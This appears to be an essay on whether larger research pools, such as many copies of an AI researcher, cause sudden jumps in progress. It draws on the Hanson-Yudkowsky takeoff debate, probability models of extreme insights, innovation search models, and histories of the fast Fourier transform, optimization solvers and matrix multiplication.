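# Whether larger pools of researchers produce sudden jumps in science and mathematics

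## What would count as a sudden jump in research output?

The pace of discovery in science and mathematics depends partly on how many researchers there are. That number has usually changed slowly, but AI systems that do research could change it fast, because anyone with one working system can run as many copies as their hardware allows. People who have thought about this disagree about whether results would simply arrive sooner, each about as important as past results, or whether a very large number of researchers might make leaps. A leap is a single discovery that advances a field decades past where anyone expected it to be.

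Mathematics and the design of algorithms (the step-by-step procedures that computers follow) are good places to look for an answer, because thinking is the main input and anyone can compare a new proof or a faster procedure with the one it replaced. But "leap" and "faster" are vague, and people who agree on every historical fact can still disagree because they use these words differently.

### Measuring a jump

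Insight size is how much one discovery moves a chosen measure of progress. If the best program for a task takes an hour and a new idea cuts that to thirty minutes, the idea's size is a factor of two in running time. A mathematician might use a proved bound as the measure, and a historian of science might count citations. The size of an advance can depend heavily on the measure. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technology for its bearing on AI, examined the first nuclear weapons in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). In energy released per unit of weight, they equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosives. In explosive power per dollar, the group found no clear advance, though the evidence was weak.

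Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large insights rather than many small ones. The economist Robin Hanson often uses the word, applying it to innovation, secrets and citations, among other things, according to the wiki entry *Lumpiness*. Suppose two fields each advance by 100 units in a decade, one through a hundred insights of one unit each and the other through one insight of 60 units and forty of one unit. The second field is far lumpier. In the 38 technological trends that AI Impacts examined, large and clear jumps accounted for 14% of total progress on average, and 38% in the trends that had at least one. The group had picked trends that looked likely to jump, so technology in general is probably less lumpy.

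The research pool is the number of human and artificial minds working on a field's problems, weighted by the time they spend. Two mathematicians who each spend half their working week on number theory add one full-time mind to its pool. An AI system that works day and night adds more than one, and a thousand copies add a thousand times as much.

A discontinuity is one advance that moves a measure well beyond its past trend. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), sizes it by the number of years of past progress that would have brought the same improvement. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation, which for a steady trend comes to this:

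discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (past progress per year) − (years since the last value)

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed years so that it doesn't count a discontinuity when a field stands still for a century and then returns to its trend by making up all the expected progress at once. The group calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years, large if it is at least a hundred, and robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

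AI Impacts excludes jumps from zero, because every measure that begins at zero has one. For example, the first scooter of a given brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress under the formula. AI Impacts also looks for natural measures, ones that somebody was trying to improve, because someone inventive can always construct a measure with a jump in it.

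AI Impacts gives chess programs as an example. It first found a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. When it measured again for *Historic trends in chess AI*, using the rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, it found a discontinuity of four years in 2008. The jump came partly from an idea. According to *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), the chess master Larry Kaufman had a way of using field testing to tune a program's evaluation function, the formula that scores a position, and this helped produce a big gain in strength between versions 2.3.1 and 3 of the program Rybka. But at about the same time, the Swedish association that compiled the ratings had also moved some programs to a faster computer. Two other rating lists rose sharply without any change of hardware, so the software gain was real, though it didn't account for the whole jump. Even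 with the new computer included, the jump was well short of ten years. AI Impacts found it notable only because progress in computer chess had otherwise been so regular.

### A step in the curve or a steeper slope

A level jump is a sudden one-time gain, after which progress may return to its old rate. A rate increase is a lasting rise in the speed of progress, without any single large step. Here is an invented measure that rises by two units a year until something changes in year 3.

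| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 100 | 102 | 104 | 126 | 128 | 130 | 132 | 134 | 136 |
| Rate increase | 100 | 102 | 104 | 110 | 116 | 122 | 128 | 134 | 140 |

In the upper series, the measure gains 22 units in year 3 and then returns to its old pace of two units a year. Year 3 therefore contains eleven years of progress at the old pace, which is a discontinuity of ten years. In the lower series, the pace triples to six units a year and stays there. The first fast year is a discontinuity of only two years, and no later year stands out from its neighbours. But the lower series catches up in year 7 and is ahead from year 8 on. The rate increase is therefore much better for where the field stands after fifty years, though the level jump is the greater worry for someone concerned about being taken by surprise.

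The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes a similar distinction for AI, between a discontinuous takeoff and a fast but continuous one. The two are hard to tell apart when the rate of progress increases very greatly. If the pace in the lower series had risen a hundredfold instead of threefold, the yearly figures would show 100 years of old progress between year 2 and year 3, and the formula would give a discontinuity of 99 years. That progress could have come from thousands of ordinary insights and no large one, in which case daily figures would show a steep but even climb. Yearly figures alone therefore cannot show whether a jump came from one advance or many.

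*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a thought experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, takes this point to its limit. Minds that ran a million times as fast as human ones would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would pass for them in 20.9 hours. AI Impacts similarly concedes that when AI systems improve AI systems, each step might be only a little faster than the last. Strictly, there would then be no discontinuity, though people living through it might see little difference.

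In some historical cases, a sudden jump also came with a faster rate of progress. In 1987 a new ceramic compound raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, or carries current without resistance. AI Impacts estimates that this advance equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Around the same time, the pace of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Land speed records were rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before the first jet-propelled car, and by 164 a year soon after it. In such cases the size of the initial jump understates the effect of the advance, which also opened a line of work where the next gains were easier to find.

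### Where the question arose

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Much of the debate concerned lumpiness, or how far progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team had built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system by 1968, explicitly to use better tools to make still better tools. Engelbart understood the main ideas decades early, but his team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that useful tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights" that a large community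 of builders and users accumulates. About ten years later, in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he still held that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations, citing research on the subject, and granted nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as possible exceptions.

Yudkowsky expected that a few deep changes in how thinking works would matter far more than the number of thinkers. Farming had multiplied the human population, but in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much accumulated thought, especially before writing and telephones. He suspected that the more important change came when one person could spend a whole life on a topic that a hundred farmers had only pondered now and then.

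Hanson introduced the idea of minds as cheap labour to the exchange in a post on emulations, software copies of human brains detailed enough to do the work of the people copied. He expected some project to start selling them once their cost fell well below the wages of some human profession. Carl Shulman drew a more drastic conclusion from this scenario in guest posts. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* he pointed out that once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, computing hardware replaces the supply of experts as the limit on research. A project that had made good progress with a few thousand people could then run many millions of copies. Hanson and Yudkowsky record that elsewhere in the exchange Shulman asked what a million, and then a billion, copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could do for AI research.

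Shulman's scenario does not depend on large insights. He quotes and builds on Hanson's forecast that most gains in emulation would come from many small improvements. The explosion in his account comes from the size of the workforce and the feedback between better software and more emulated workers, so it is an extreme rate increase. Hanson's view of the size of insights is therefore compatible with Shulman's view of the speed of events.

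The argument resumed when AI systems began to improve rapidly by a different route, machine learning, in which programs learn from data. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual change, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his dispute with Yudkowsky. AI systems now do some research themselves, including in mathematics, so the question of what a larger pool of researchers would discover is more practical than it was when people had to reason about emulated brains.

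### The argument from past insights

Hanson's side of the exchange suggests a historical argument against leaps. It runs in three steps.

1. The insights of the past had certain sizes. Someone who goes through a field's record can tell how many were small, how many were middling and how few were large.
2. A new researcher is one more person drawing from that same distribution of sizes, so a larger pool means more draws each year.
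3. Output therefore speeds up, roughly in proportion to the pool, while the typical insight stays as large as it always was. Leaps remain rare among discoveries.

Suppose a field of 100 researchers has fifty insights a year, and the largest in the past century was worth three years of the field's ordinary progress. Now the pool grows tenfold overnight. The field has 500 insights a year and covers in one year the ground that used to take ten. An insight of the once-in-a-century kind turns up about once a decade. When it does, it moves the measure exactly as far as before: three years of progress at the old pace, or under four months at the new one. Against the new trend it would hardly show. (More draws should also turn up an occasional insight larger than any on record. How much larger depends on the shape of the distribution at its upper end.)

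A sudden change in the pool thus changes the slope of the curve but does not make it jump. AI Impacts doubts that the pool would change so suddenly. The owner of a new AI system can make many copies of it at once, but these mostly replace copies of a slightly worse system that usually already existed. On this view, copying can magnify a jump that has some other cause but cannot easily start one. The group's *The Biggest Technological Leaps* acknowledges two reasons why people expect software to be different: nobody has to build a factory to put a new algorithm to use, and intelligent behaviour may rest on a few simple ideas that somebody could find all at once.

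The three steps lead to their conclusion only if five further things are true.

1. The record measures size. The sizes that a historian reads off must be the sizes of insights, on a measure that people care about. They would mislead if a data point mixed an idea with a new computer, as in the chess ratings, or if an important idea did its work somewhere the measure does not reach.

2. New minds draw from the same distribution. The argument treats an added researcher as another of the kind the field already had. The term for what could differ is reach, the share of a field's open problems that a given kind of researcher could solve with enough effort. If the new minds had a longer reach than the old, their insights could be larger than any in the record, and the record would give no warning of it.

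3. Their draws are independent. What one mind finds must not depend on what the others find or try. Duplication breaks this condition: several researchers look for the same thing, and all but one of them waste their effort. Copies of a single AI system might be especially prone to it. Dependence can also help a field, when one person's result hands a tool to everyone else and a cluster of further results follows.

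4. Ideas do not run out. Each draw must leave the distribution as it was. If researchers take the easy insights first, ten times as many of them will reach the hard ones sooner, and the gain in speed will shrink as they go.

5. Minds are the scarce input. A tenfold pool gives tenfold output only if nothing else holds the work up. Any other input that limits output when minds are plentiful is a bottleneck: an experiment that takes a year whoever designs it, computing power that the new minds must share, or the labour of checking whether a claimed proof is correct.

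## What does probability theory predict when more people search for ideas?

In the argument from past insights, a larger pool of researchers has more insights each year, but their sizes follow the same distribution. Probability theory can then predict how large the year's largest insight should be and how much progress should vary from year to year. Suppose a field has 100 insights a year, and its research pool then grows a hundredfold, raising the number to 10,000. Assume for now that the sizes of the insights are independent and that a year's progress is their sum.

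### The largest of many draws

The size of the largest insight depends on the tail of the distribution, or how quickly very large sizes become rare. In an exponential distribution they become rare fast. If the average insight has size 1, about one in seven exceeds size 2 and one in 22,000 exceeds size 10. The expected largest of N draws, as a multiple of the average insight, is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

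Each term is an expected gap. The largest insight exceeds the second largest by 1 on average, the second exceeds the third by 1/2, and so on down to the smallest. Because the natural logarithm, ln N, grows very slowly, increasing the number of insights a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, less than doubles the expected largest one, from 5.2 to 9.8 times the average.

A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. If the smallest possible insight has size 1, the chance that an insight exceeds size x is x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. With α = 2, one insight in a hundred exceeds size 10 and one in ten thousand exceeds size 100. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the expected largest draw, using an exponent one higher than the α here. For many draws and α above 1, it comes to

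N^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Here it is only a constant, 1.77 for α = 2 and 2.68 for α = 1.5. When α = 2, the expected largest insight grows as the square root of N, from about 18 with 100 draws to about 177 with 10,000.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, lies between these two. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) works out how the largest draw grows for a range of distributions. For a lognormal, it eventually grows faster than any power of ln N but slower than any power of N. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, increasing the number of draws from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the typical largest insight by about four. A wide lognormal can look like a Pareto distribution over the range of observed sizes, although its far tail is thinner.

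More draws do not make the largest insight stand out more from the second largest. For Pareto draws, according to *Theory of Financial Risk*, the ratio of the largest to the second largest is on the order of 2^(1/α), or about 1.4 when α = 2. This estimate does not depend on the number of draws, N. For exponential draws, the expected gap between the two stays equal to the average size of an insight while both grow, so the largest stands out proportionally less.

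### The largest insight's share of progress

The largest insight can grow and still account for less of the year's progress.

| Distribution of sizes | Insights a year | Expected largest | Expected total | Largest ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 100 | 5.2 | 100 | 5.2% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 10,000 | 9.8 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 100 | 17.7 | 200 | 8.9% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10,000 | 177 | 20,000 | 0.9% |
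| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 100 | 57.7 | 300 | 19% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 10,000 | 1,243 | 30,000 | 4.1% |

The average Pareto insight has size α/(α − 1), which is 2 for α = 2 and 3 for α = 1.5. The expected total therefore grows in proportion to N, while the expected size of the largest insight grows only as N^(1/α). The last column divides the expected largest by the expected total, which is not quite the same as the average share. With α = 1.5 and 100 insights a year, the largest has an expected size of 58 but is below 28 in half of all years, because rare, very large insights raise the expected value.

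When α is below 1, the tail is so heavy that the distribution has no finite average. The largest of N draws is then on the order of N^(1/α). With α = 0.5, that is around 10,000 for 100 draws and around 100 million for 10,000 draws. The total grows at the same rate because a few draws make up most of it. The largest insight's share of the total therefore does not shrink toward zero as N grows.

A short calculation shows why N drops out. Call the largest insight m. The other draws all lie below m, and for large N their expected sum is about

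m × (N × m^(−α)) × α/(1 − α)

The part in brackets is the number of draws, out of N, expected to exceed m. Jones proves that for any continuous distribution, the variation in this number approaches a fixed pattern with an average of 1 as N grows. On average, then, all the other insights together come to α/(1 − α) times the largest. With α = 0.5, they add up to about as much as the largest, whether the field has 100 insights or 10,000. Nguyen (2018) shows in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples with Regularly Varying Tail* that the largest insight's share falls steadily as α rises. At α = 1, this share shrinks as the field grows, but only about as fast as 1/ln N.

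### Why a larger pool can progress more smoothly

Suppose that insights arrive at random, so that the number in a given year varies around N, and that their sizes have a finite variance. Lucky and unlucky draws then partly cancel. If the average size is m and the standard deviation is s, each expected insight adds m to the year's expected progress and m² + s² to its variance. The standard deviation of the year's progress, as a fraction of its mean, is

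√(1 + s²/m²) ÷ √N

If the sizes of insights follow an exponential distribution, s equals m, so yearly progress typically varies by 14% around its mean with 100 insights a year and by 1.4% with 10,000. The larger pool finds larger insights, but its progress is smoother. On a graph of the field's cumulative progress, the larger pool's line is a hundred times steeper and wobbles a tenth as much relative to its slope.

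This rule holds only when α is above 2, because otherwise the variance is infinite. For α between 1 and 2, progress still becomes smoother as the pool grows, but more slowly. With α = 1.5, the relative fluctuations shrink as the cube root of N, so a pool a hundred times larger fluctuates about a fifth as much instead of a tenth. Below 1, they do not shrink at all. *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (2021) adds that whenever α is below 2, an extraordinarily large total almost always comes from exactly one giant draw, with the others comparatively small. In such a field, an extraordinary year would almost always be due to one extraordinary discovery. The argument against leaps therefore depends heavily on the measured tails of real fields.

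### Jumps made of small insights

Smoothing also fails in a case described by the wiki entry *Lumpiness*, where a field needs many small insights but most of them have almost no effect until their number crosses a threshold. For example, a theorem's proof might need 200 lemmas, or intermediate results, which researchers can work on separately. A pool that proves ten lemmas a year would take twenty years to prove the theorem, with no visible progress until then. A pool a hundred times larger would take about ten weeks. The jump is the same size but comes much sooner. Progress becomes smooth again if the field has thousands of such theorems under way, because each finished theorem counts as one draw and the draws average out. This doesn't happen if the whole measure of progress depends on a single threshold.

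There can also be a threshold in how many past attempts searchers draw on. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models people who repeatedly attempt something with many parts, such as a grant proposal. For each part, a person either makes a new version or reuses the best version from the last few attempts, and the better that version is, the more likely they are to reuse it. People who look back over too few attempts lose good versions soon after finding them, and their work stops improving. Looking back over one or two more attempts can be enough for steady improvement.

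Yin and colleagues compared the model with 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and with records of start-ups and terrorist attacks. People who eventually succeeded started out no better than those who never did, but the time between their failures shrank, as the model predicts. The evidence is indirect because the study measured timing and performance, not what people remembered. Among the grant applicants, the early gains in quality by those who eventually succeeded were also statistically weak. If research works this way, a small change in how well a kind of mind builds on its own failures could suddenly make a large, stagnant pool productive.

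A stock of easy problems can also produce a jump. Suppose a field solves 50 problems a year and has 500 left that its present methods can settle, while every other problem takes ten times as much work. If the pool of researchers grows tenfold, the field solves all 500 in the first year and then 50 hard ones a year. The first year produces a level jump worth nine extra years of progress at the old rate, even though no single insight was unusually large.

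### When only the best idea counts

Adding up insights is a good way to measure progress in a field where every result remains useful. But a factory that finds a better process abandons the old one, so economists who model innovation as a search often measure progress by the best idea found so far. In their models, extra searchers achieve less than they do when insights are added up.

Muth's 1986 paper *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* models a manufacturer as searching at random among a fixed population of methods. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, explain the simplest version. Each attempt produces a method whose cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the manufacturer keeps the cheapest method found. After t attempts the expected cost is 1/(1 + t), or a tenth after nine attempts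 and a hundredth after ninety-nine. A successful attempt halves the cost on average, but the chance of success equals the current cost, so successes become rarer as the process improves.

Muth's result requires the distribution of costs to follow a power law at its low end. If the chance of finding a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, the expected cost falls as t^(−1/γ). Output per dollar is one divided by cost, so this is the same as assuming that output per dollar has a Pareto tail with α = γ.

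McNerney and colleagues extend the model to technologies with many parts, where changing one part alters the costs of others. In their simulations, costs fall steadily if several parts are about equally hard to improve. If one part is much harder to improve than the rest, it eventually makes up most of the total cost, which then stays nearly flat for long stretches and drops suddenly when somebody improves that part. More searchers would make those drops come sooner without making them larger.

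Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, applies the same logic to a whole economy. His model works as follows.

1. Each researcher has ideas at a constant average rate. Each idea concerns a random product and has a quality drawn from a fixed distribution.
2. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for that product. The second idea has a chance of 1/2 of doing so, the third 1/3, and the hundredth 1/100. After I ideas, the expected number of patents is therefore about ln I + 0.58, whatever the distribution.
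3. A steady flow of patents thus requires the accumulated stock of research to grow by a constant percentage each year, and so the number of researchers must keep growing.
4. Productivity then grows at a constant rate only if the average patent improves on the previous best by the same percentage, however good that previous best was. Kortum proves that only a Pareto distribution has this property.

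The productivity growth rate equals the growth rate of the research stock divided by α. Kortum noted that econometric estimates of 1/α were generally below 0.1, which implies an α above 10. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note, gives a formula by which the average patent is a 10% improvement when α = 11. At that value, about one patent in 2,000 at least doubles quality. Neither figure depends on the number of researchers. Kortum also assumes a vast number of products, so the randomness of individual improvements averages out across them.

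His equations imply that a sudden increase in the pool has a large but temporary effect. Suppose α is 10, the number of researchers has long grown by 4% a year, and the pool suddenly grows tenfold before resuming its 4% growth. Productivity growth rises from 0.4% a year to 4%. Ten years later it is down to about 1%, and it keeps falling towards its old rate because the growing stock of past ideas gets harder to beat. In the long run, productivity is only 26% higher than it would have been. If progress were the sum of the insights, the tenfold pool would keep making ten times as much progress every year.

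That pessimism depends on the distribution staying fixed. In an earlier model, from *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976), applied research searches a given distribution while basic research shifts it. *Innovation as a search process* points out that if the distribution never shifts and the number of researchers is constant, innovation eventually dies out. The published version of Kortum's model, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), allows past research to improve the distribution that later researchers draw from.

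*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) starts from the fact that new ideas often combine old ones, as plant breeders cross existing varieties. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly. If each of 20 ingredients can be in or out of a recipe, there are about a million recipes, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is the ability to turn so many potential ideas into usable ones. His argument doesn't depend on the distribution of ideas having any particular tail. A larger pool of researchers relaxes the limit if they can sort most combinations by thinking, but it helps much less if each combination needs a long experiment.

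Jones combines Weitzman's recipes with Kortum's draws. When Paul Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, Jones recounts, George Akerlof asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones therefore gives each recipe a random productivity and lets the economy use the best. With an exponential tail, the productivity of the best of K recipes grows only as ln K. But N ingredients make 2^N recipes, so the best recipe's productivity grows in proportion to N. If the number of ingredients that researchers have evaluated grows by 2% a year, so does the best recipe's productivity, which means steady growth no longer needs a Pareto tail.

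Growth in this model still depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. If productivities follow a bell curve, the productivity of the best recipe grows by 1% a year instead of 2%, and if they follow a lognormal, its growth rate rises without limit.

Kortum and Jones also disagree about the size of the typical improvement. Under Kortum's Pareto tail, the average improvement is a constant percentage, so a constant number of patents a year can sustain growth. Under Jones's thin tails, improvements shrink in percentage terms, so sustaining growth takes ever more of them. Kortum could point to the number of patents granted to US inventors, which was around 40,000 in 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones replies that by 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 a year, 186,000 of them to US inventors. Kortum's model would imply an eightfold rise in economic growth from such an increase, but no such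 rise occurred. Jones concedes that legal changes may have altered what a patent represents, so the counts are evidence for small steps but don't settle the matter.

These models also imply that a huge pool could not make all its draws at once. Jones notes that new ideas can serve as ingredients for later ones, so the telephone and the semiconductor had to come before the smartphone. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) similarly reports, from work that built on Muth, that complex designs are out of reach until somebody has made designs of intermediate complexity.

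The assumption of independent draws also gives better searchers almost no advantage. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham observes that if every option's value is an independent draw, the only intelligence a searcher needs is to remember which options they have tried. He thinks discovering new species is roughly like this. But in protein folding, known cases reveal a pattern that predicts distant ones, so a searcher who grasps it can skip most of the bad draws. Jones leaves open what happens when recipes that share ingredients have related values.

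## How large have single insights been in mathematics and algorithms?

For algorithms, counts of operations show how much larger a field's biggest insights are than the rest. In pure mathematics, most of the evidence is about when people solved problems, not how large their insights were.

### The fast Fourier transform

A Fourier transform converts n measurements of a signal, such as a sound sampled n times, into the strengths of n frequencies. Each strength is a sum over all n measurements, so the direct calculation takes about n² multiplications. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a much faster procedure, the fast Fourier transform.

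1. Separate the even-numbered measurements from the odd-numbered ones and transform each half. Together, the two half-size transforms take 2 × (n/2)² = n²/2 multiplications, half as many as before.
2. Combine the two results into the full transform, which takes about n further operations.
3. Handle each half in the same way, then each quarter, and so on down to single measurements.

There are log₂ n rounds of halving, and each costs about n operations, so the total is about n log₂ n.

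| Measurements (n) | Direct (n²) | Fast (n log₂ n) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 64 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million |

A machine that does a million operations a second would take 11.5 days to transform a million measurements by the direct method and 20 seconds by the fast one. For n measurements, the speedup is n ÷ log₂ n. Since the logarithm grows very slowly, the speedup grows almost as fast as n.

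This makes it hard to give the insight a single size. If computers double in speed every two years, the fast transform was worth 13 years of hardware progress to someone with a thousand measurements, 31 years to someone with a million and 50 years to someone with a billion. All three would count as substantial jumps by AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But the IBM 7094, a leading scientific computer of the early 1960s, could hold only about 32,000 numbers in its main memory, so the larger gains came later, as people collected more data.

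### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming means choosing quantities to minimize a total, such as cost, while meeting a list of constraints. Doubling a quantity must double its contribution to the total and to each constraint. One example is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 made such problems practical to solve. The constraints enclose a region with flat faces, and if there is a best solution, at least one corner of the region attains it. The method moves from one corner to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbouring corner is better.

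Bixby (2012) describes later developments in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*. He co-founded the companies behind two of the leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, so he is not a neutral observer, but he ran unusually thorough tests. In an early application of the simplex method, a diet problem with 77 variables and 21 constraints took 120 days of human labour to solve. By the 1980s many people thought that the method had matured and that only faster machines would bring further gains.

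In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another procedure, the ellipsoid method, solves linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof mattered a great deal to theorists, but according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), nobody has made the method satisfactorily fast in practice. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method had a far better theoretical bound and was also usable. It cuts through the interior of the region instead of following the edges.

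Karmarkar's method had a large effect, though much of it was indirect. AT&T tried to sell software based on the method and largely failed. Other researchers noticed that the method was closely connected to earlier work by Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick, and they developed what are now called barrier methods from the two. The excitement also revived interest in the simplex method. One variant, the dual simplex, dated from 1954, but software used it almost entirely in a supporting role until programmers turned it into a general-purpose method around 1990.

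Bixby found that between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made CPLEX about 3,300 times as fast at linear programming and better machines contributed another factor of 1,600, for a combined speedup of about 5.3 million. For each test problem he used whichever was fastest of the original simplex, the dual simplex and a barrier method. By 2012 the original simplex was rarely the fastest. But no one can say how much of the 3,300-fold gain came from Karmarkar's insight, because the barrier methods also needed years of work on the underlying linear algebra, and the simplex method was improving at the same time.

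The history of mixed-integer programming makes it easier to separate large steps from small ones. The field deals with optimization problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks a firm buys. Solvers first ignore this requirement. If the solution includes 2.5 trucks, they split the problem into one version with at most two trucks and another with at least three. They keep splitting and discard any version that cannot beat the best whole-number solution found so far. They also add cutting planes, which are constraints that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones.

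In late 2007 Bixby tested twelve successive versions of CPLEX, the oldest from 1991, on identical machines. He gave each version 1,892 real-world problems, with up to 30,000 seconds per problem. He compared each version with the one before and took the geometric mean of the speed ratios. Multiplying the eleven means gave a speedup of more than 29,000-fold from software alone.

The largest single step, in 1998, was a little over tenfold. The next largest, nearly 5.5-fold, came when the dual simplex matured. The other nine steps together gave a factor of about 530, or roughly a doubling per release. Measured in doublings, the largest step accounts for 22% of the total gain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) puts the field's average pace over 21 years at a doubling every 13 months, so even a tenfold gain equals only about 3.6 years of typical progress.

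Even this step combined many ideas rather than one insight. For some thirty years theorists had published ideas that could speed up integer programming, and commercial solvers used virtually none of them. For the 1998 version, the CPLEX team set out to add as many as possible at once. A chart in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* labels the result "Mining Theoretical Backlog". More theorists would mainly have added to the backlog, while more people turning theory into software would have produced the gain sooner and probably spread it over several smaller steps.

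Later accounts agree that the gains came from many ideas. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold software speedup between 1991 and 2015 and lists better cutting planes, heuristics, branching rules and preprocessing among the causes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise concludes that no single technique explains the gains. Progress has since slowed. Gurobi's four yearly releases from 2022 to 2025 together made the solver only about 1.4 times as fast, according to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a collection of discovery records by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

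The steady climb before that came partly from averaging over so many problems. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that on average computers had become about 20 times as fast, linear-programming algorithms nine times and integer-programming algorithms about 50 times. But they describe a very different pattern for single integer programs, which first go from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of better algorithms. Solving them then gets steadily faster as both algorithms and machines improve. Once they are easy, usually only better machines help.

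The same can happen with very large linear programs. When one with 29 million variables became public in January 2008, no solver could handle it. In April 2009 CPLEX solved it in 139 days, and about a decade later a modern solver on a much larger machine took 16.5 hours. For anyone who needed the answer, the first solution was a sudden jump of the kind that AI Impacts leaves out of its counts, but it would hardly have changed an average over hundreds of problems.

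### The matrix-multiplication exponent

Theorists often measure an algorithm by an exponent instead of a running time. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices, or grids of numbers, takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same method also works on larger matrices when each is split into a 2 × 2 arrangement of blocks, and it can be repeated on smaller and smaller blocks. The number of operations then grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.8074.

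By 1990, a series of further ideas had lowered the exponent to 2.3755. According to METR, the record as of 2024 was 2.371339. The six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total.

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, Strassen's idea cuts the number of operations about sixfold. Improvements between 1969 and 1990 cut it by a further factor of 53, and those since 1990 by another 4%. The exponent can't fall below 2, because the product of two n × n matrices contains n² numbers. Researchers had lowered the exponent 62% of the way from 3 to 2 by 1990, and 63% by 2024.

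Nobody knows whether an exponent of 2 is possible. If it is, one more insight could still lower the exponent far more than all the work of the past three decades has. The history since 1990 suggests that steady work along known lines now gains very little, but it is weak evidence about the size of the largest insight still to be found.

### Surveys of many algorithms

People quote the figures for linear solvers partly because they are impressive, so they are a poor guide to algorithms in general. Two surveys covered a wider range of algorithms.

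Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, examined logical satisfiability problems, game playing (chess and Go), the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (which includes linear programming) and machine learning. She gathered competition results, rating lists and published benchmarks, and where possible estimated how much of the gain came from hardware. In many of these areas, algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Improvements tended to be incremental and formed fairly smooth curves on a scale of years. Chess programs, for example, had gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades, and faster machines plausibly accounted for roughly half of that.

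Grace's most detailed data concern satisfiability (SAT) problems, which involve determining whether some way of setting variables to true or false makes a logical formula true. She compared 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, two years apart, between 2007 and 2011. The best solving time fell by 35% on average. The ratios of new time to old were spread almost evenly between zero and one, so a few problems took a tiny fraction of their earlier time while others hardly changed. Solving times improved by 24% a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9% a year for those that had taken less than a second. Progress was faster on hard problems, but it didn't come mainly from a few very hard ones suddenly becoming easy.

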